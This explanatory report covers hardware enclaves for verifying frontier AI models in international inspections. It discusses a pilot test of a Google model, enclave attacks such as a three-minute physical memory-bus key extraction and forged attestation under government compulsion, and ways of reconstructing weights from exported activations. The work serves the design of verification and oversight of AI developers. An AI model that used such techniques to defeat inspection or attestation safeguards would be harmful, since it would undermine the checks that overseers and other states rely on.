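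AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so the enclave released the answers and not just a score. Still, a few pages of answers contain far less data than the weights.

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it. They published no scores. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can work with a real commercial model and real secret questions, but it does not show how safe the model is.

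The enclave arrangement had acknowledged weaknesses. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it could not check all of the code. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it, but they cannot reproduce individual builds because doing so requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

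Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify that the cloud was working as intended. If it had wanted to read the questions, it could have tried hidden code, an altered operating system or a false verification. There is no sign that it did, and a company with a reputation to protect would have had little to gain, but an inspector from a rival state could not rely on that. The pilot also did little to test whether the enclave would protect a developer's weights, because the weights never left Google's computers.

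It was still a large advance on the first attempt, a 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The researcher running the test could see the model's entire architecture. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret ones, and the test data was five rows from a public set of biology questions, so a failure of the enclave would have exposed nothing secret.

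In the 2024 trial, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Two years later, Trask, Messing and colleagues still found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. An inspectorate would avoid much of this delay if both sides approved a general testing program in advance.

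### When one government controls both companies

Anyone who uses an enclave assumes that the company running the computer and the company that made the chip will not work together against them. A bank that rents computers can reasonably assume this, because a chipmaker would lose business if it helped cloud companies read their customers' data. But a government might order both companies to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone.

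The order might only have to require the manufacturer to certify a single false key, which could let an ordinary computer pass as an enclave. Inspectors would find the signature valid and send their questions to a machine whose owner could read them and invent the results.

The lowest layers of software are another weak point, because Intel and AMD do not publish the source code. Trask, Messing and colleagues are partly reassured that these layers are identical for every customer, which prevents a cloud company from altering them to target one user. But a manufacturer acting under orders could presumably sign a special version for one machine.

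Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. The rest of the supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. China also makes AI chips, but American inspectors would have the same doubts about them.

| Model, site and chips | Risk to the inspectors | Risk to the model's owner |
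|---|---|---|
| American model and site, American chips, Chinese inspectors | Washington could compel both companies, read the questions and forge the results | Small, unless the inspectors can break the enclave |
| Chinese model and site, American chips, American inspectors | Chinese staff could attack the machine physically | Washington could use a hidden flaw in the chips to extract weights, if the data had a way out |
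| Chinese model and site, Chinese chips, American inspectors | Beijing could compel both companies, read the questions and forge the results | Small, unless the inspectors can break the enclave |
| Chinese model, neutral site, American chips, American inspectors | The host could attack the machine physically | Washington could extract weights with the host's help |

The owner's weights are safest at home on domestic chips, which is also where foreign inspectors have the least reason to believe the results.

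### What attacks since 2025 have shown

Some attackers would not need the manufacturer's help. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack that extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. It also defeats the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on the Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

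The manufacturers did not dispute the findings, but they regard physical attacks as outside what their enclaves are meant to stop. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore did not plan a fix. Intel likewise kept its existing position in *TEE.fail* (2025). The manufacturers sometimes fix flaws outside that scope, though. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains.

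The manufacturers' position makes sense for cloud computing, where the provider guards the building and its customers mainly worry about hackers and dishonest administrators, but in an arms inspection the people guarding the building may be the ones the inspectors suspect.

An enclave mainly protects the party without physical access to the machine, and a successful physical attack removes that protection. The attack would expose the inspectors' questions if the machine is in the developer's data centre, or the weights if it is in an agency's laboratory.

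Guarding the building would not be enough either. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in AMD's enclaves that a dishonest cloud operator could exploit through software alone, and AMD has since patched it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Attestation reports include the chip's firmware version, so both sides could refuse to use a machine without the latest fixes, though this would not help against flaws that only an intelligence agency knows about.

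### Tests that look inside the model

In the Google pilot, the evaluators asked questions and read answers. Inspectors searching for a backdoor or a hidden ability might need white-box access, which would let their own code read the model's activations or fine-tune it. An enclave can prove which code ran, but that code could still be written to copy the weights into its results.

Even honest-looking results can reveal weights. A unit in a neural network multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a unit has two weights, and an inspector sees that it turns the inputs 1 and 2 into 8, and the inputs 3 and 1 into 9. Only the weights 2 and 3 fit both observations:

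- 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8
- 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9

Calculating the weights of a unit that has 10,000 of them takes about 10,000 observations. An inspector could collect that many by running about 25 pages of text through the model and exporting the raw activations. The same text would provide observations for every unit in the layer, so the inspector could calculate the whole layer's weights, at least approximately.

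The list of approved functions would not prevent test code from copying the weights into a table of results. The list blocks network connections, but copying the weights takes only ordinary arithmetic, which any useful test needs.

A strict limit on the size of the results works much better, as it does with yes-or-no answers. If inspectors run 200 tests and the enclave releases one whole number from 0 to 100 for each, the results carry at most 175 bytes, whatever the inspectors' code does. The developer would then have little need to read that code, so the inspectors could keep their methods secret.

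The guarantee holds only if data cannot leave the enclave any other way. A program could send a message by finishing early or late, so the enclave should release all results at a fixed time. NVIDIA already disables some detailed timing and profiling tools in its protected mode to prevent such leaks. The limit must also cover the whole inspection, as the site's cap on outgoing data does.

An enclave can still leak short secrets. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, points out that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive, and that number fits in a few bytes. To protect such facts, a developer's engineers will have to review the inspectors' code, and the inspectors will have to accept revealing something about their methods.

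Inspectors learn less under this limit. They can't tell from a score of 37 what went wrong, and people who study activations usually have to explore the data before they know what to look for. They could do most of the exploring on an open-weight model and bring a finished test to the enclave, though a test that works on one model may fail on another.

Another option is to put a second AI model in the enclave to study the raw activations and choose a verdict from a fixed list. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trust could be very useful for such work, but that it depends on favourable progress in the technology. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not trained the second model in its own favour.

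Fine-tuning is easier to contain, since the retrained model can stay in the enclave and be deleted when the test ends. Inspectors would receive only the model's scores from before and after fine-tuning.

### Models that need many chips

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but a one-terabyte model would need at least thirteen of the same type. Each chip has to supply proof that it is genuine, and the connections between chips need encryption.

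The best measurements so far come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used a server with eight newer NVIDIA chips, which has enough memory for a one-terabyte model. They ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off:

| Task | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
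| Running a model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

Badly configured software ran 30–40% slower. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, so it slows training more than answering questions. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their results support the claim that a well-run test should be less than 5% slower. A slowdown that small is no reason to reject enclaves for inspections.

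Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection resists attack. They also did not take measurements on several servers working together, a setup that full fine-tuning of a one-terabyte model would need.

Manufacturers are moving to larger protected systems. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the speed is nearly the same as without encryption. It is harder to prove that the whole cabinet is genuine. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, lists a June talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of chips and switches as one trusted system.

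One compromised part could be enough to expose the weights. If each of the 108 processors and AI chips independently had a 0.1% chance of having been tampered with, the chance that at least one had been would be about 10%. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warn that the timing of messages between chips might reveal facts about a model even when nobody can read the messages. An inspectorate should therefore use as few chips as the test allows, even if the test takes longer.

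### Is the tested model the one in use?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) observes that organisations sometimes claim to run one program when outsiders suspect them of running another. Enclaves could help to catch an AI developer that deployed a different model from the one inspectors tested, if they protected both models.

The weights enter the enclave after it has measured its software, so the ordinary attestation does not cover them. The testing program would have to compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the signed result. Enclaves on the deployed servers would report fingerprints of their weights in the same way, and inspectors could compare them.

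*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that does much of this with the open-weight model Llama 3.1. An enclave runs the audit and posts the signed result in a public register. Users can then check that the model answering them is the one that passed. Inspectors could do the same without visiting a data centre, by posing as ordinary customers and asking for an attestation at times the developer could not predict.

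This would require developers to run their public services in enclaves. Enclaves would slow the services only slightly, but some older AI chips don't support them and would need replacing. An attestation covers only the server that produced it, so a developer could still keep a different model on a server that no customer reaches.

Inspectors need to check more than the weights, because the surrounding software also affects what a model can do. The same model may be far more dangerous with access to hacking tools or more time to work on a problem. Scher and Thiergart therefore want both the code and the weights to match. But developers change the software often, and every change alters its fingerprint. It would be more practical to require an exact match only for the weights and test the model with the strongest tools available, since the developer could add those tools later.

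### Making enclaves strong enough for inspections

Some cryptographic methods let a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout, which could in principle remove the need to trust the chip. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reports that they are 100 to 10,000 times slower. A test that normally takes an hour would take between four days and nearly fourteen months. For large models, the realistic options are to improve the hardware and the guards.

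Tamper-resistant enclosures would address physical attacks directly. A tamper-evident case, which shows if someone has opened it, is enough to protect the test results because inspectors can discard them and repeat the test. To protect the weights, the enclosure would have to erase the keys or destroy the chip as soon as it detected an intrusion, since a thief would otherwise have the weights before anyone noticed.

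Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one system of this kind in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such protection may have to withstand attackers as capable as states. A state could buy a dozen copies and practise opening them, so a design that survives a few months of testing by friendly researchers might still fail. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than twenty experts, who ranked wider use of enclaves as the fourth most important priority in AI security and a tamper-proof module for weights as the eighth.

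**Chips that both sides trust** would also address the risk of a manufacturer acting under government orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes open designs for the security features, which engineers from each side could study. The two sides would then scan finished chips to check that they matched the design. How to make that comparison is still a research problem, and the companies that make leading AI chips would have to adopt the design. This could take many years.

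The inspectorate could already take a cheaper precaution by buying ordinary chips through several dealers and letting each side pick some at random. A manufacturer could not tell which chips would be used in an inspection, so to sabotage one it would have to put the same hidden flaw in all of them and risk one of its many other customers finding it. Random buying would not help if ordinary chips already had such a flaw.

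Putting an enclave inside a guarded site combines two imperfect protections that fail in different ways. If guards from both sides watch the machine, nobody should get three minutes alone with it. The enclave hides the weights from the inspectors and their questions from the developer's staff. Baker and colleagues also propose small groups of computers that both sides physically secure, though they list these among the things that still need to be built.

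Guards would also make a false certificate less useful. Inspectors who connect to a distant machine have only the certificate as evidence that its chip is genuine. If they helped to choose the chip, watched engineers install it and sealed the case themselves, a forged certificate for some other computer would not fool them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the same weakness remotely by seeking assurance that an enclave is running in a known data centre.

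Neither the guards nor the enclave would stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw built into every chip. The attacker still could not send a terabyte of weights through a slow outgoing link with a cap on total data, but could falsify results, and control tests with an open-weight model would expose only crude falsification. Running the same test on chips from two manufacturers in different countries would be a stronger check, because a government would have to compromise both to make the false results agree.
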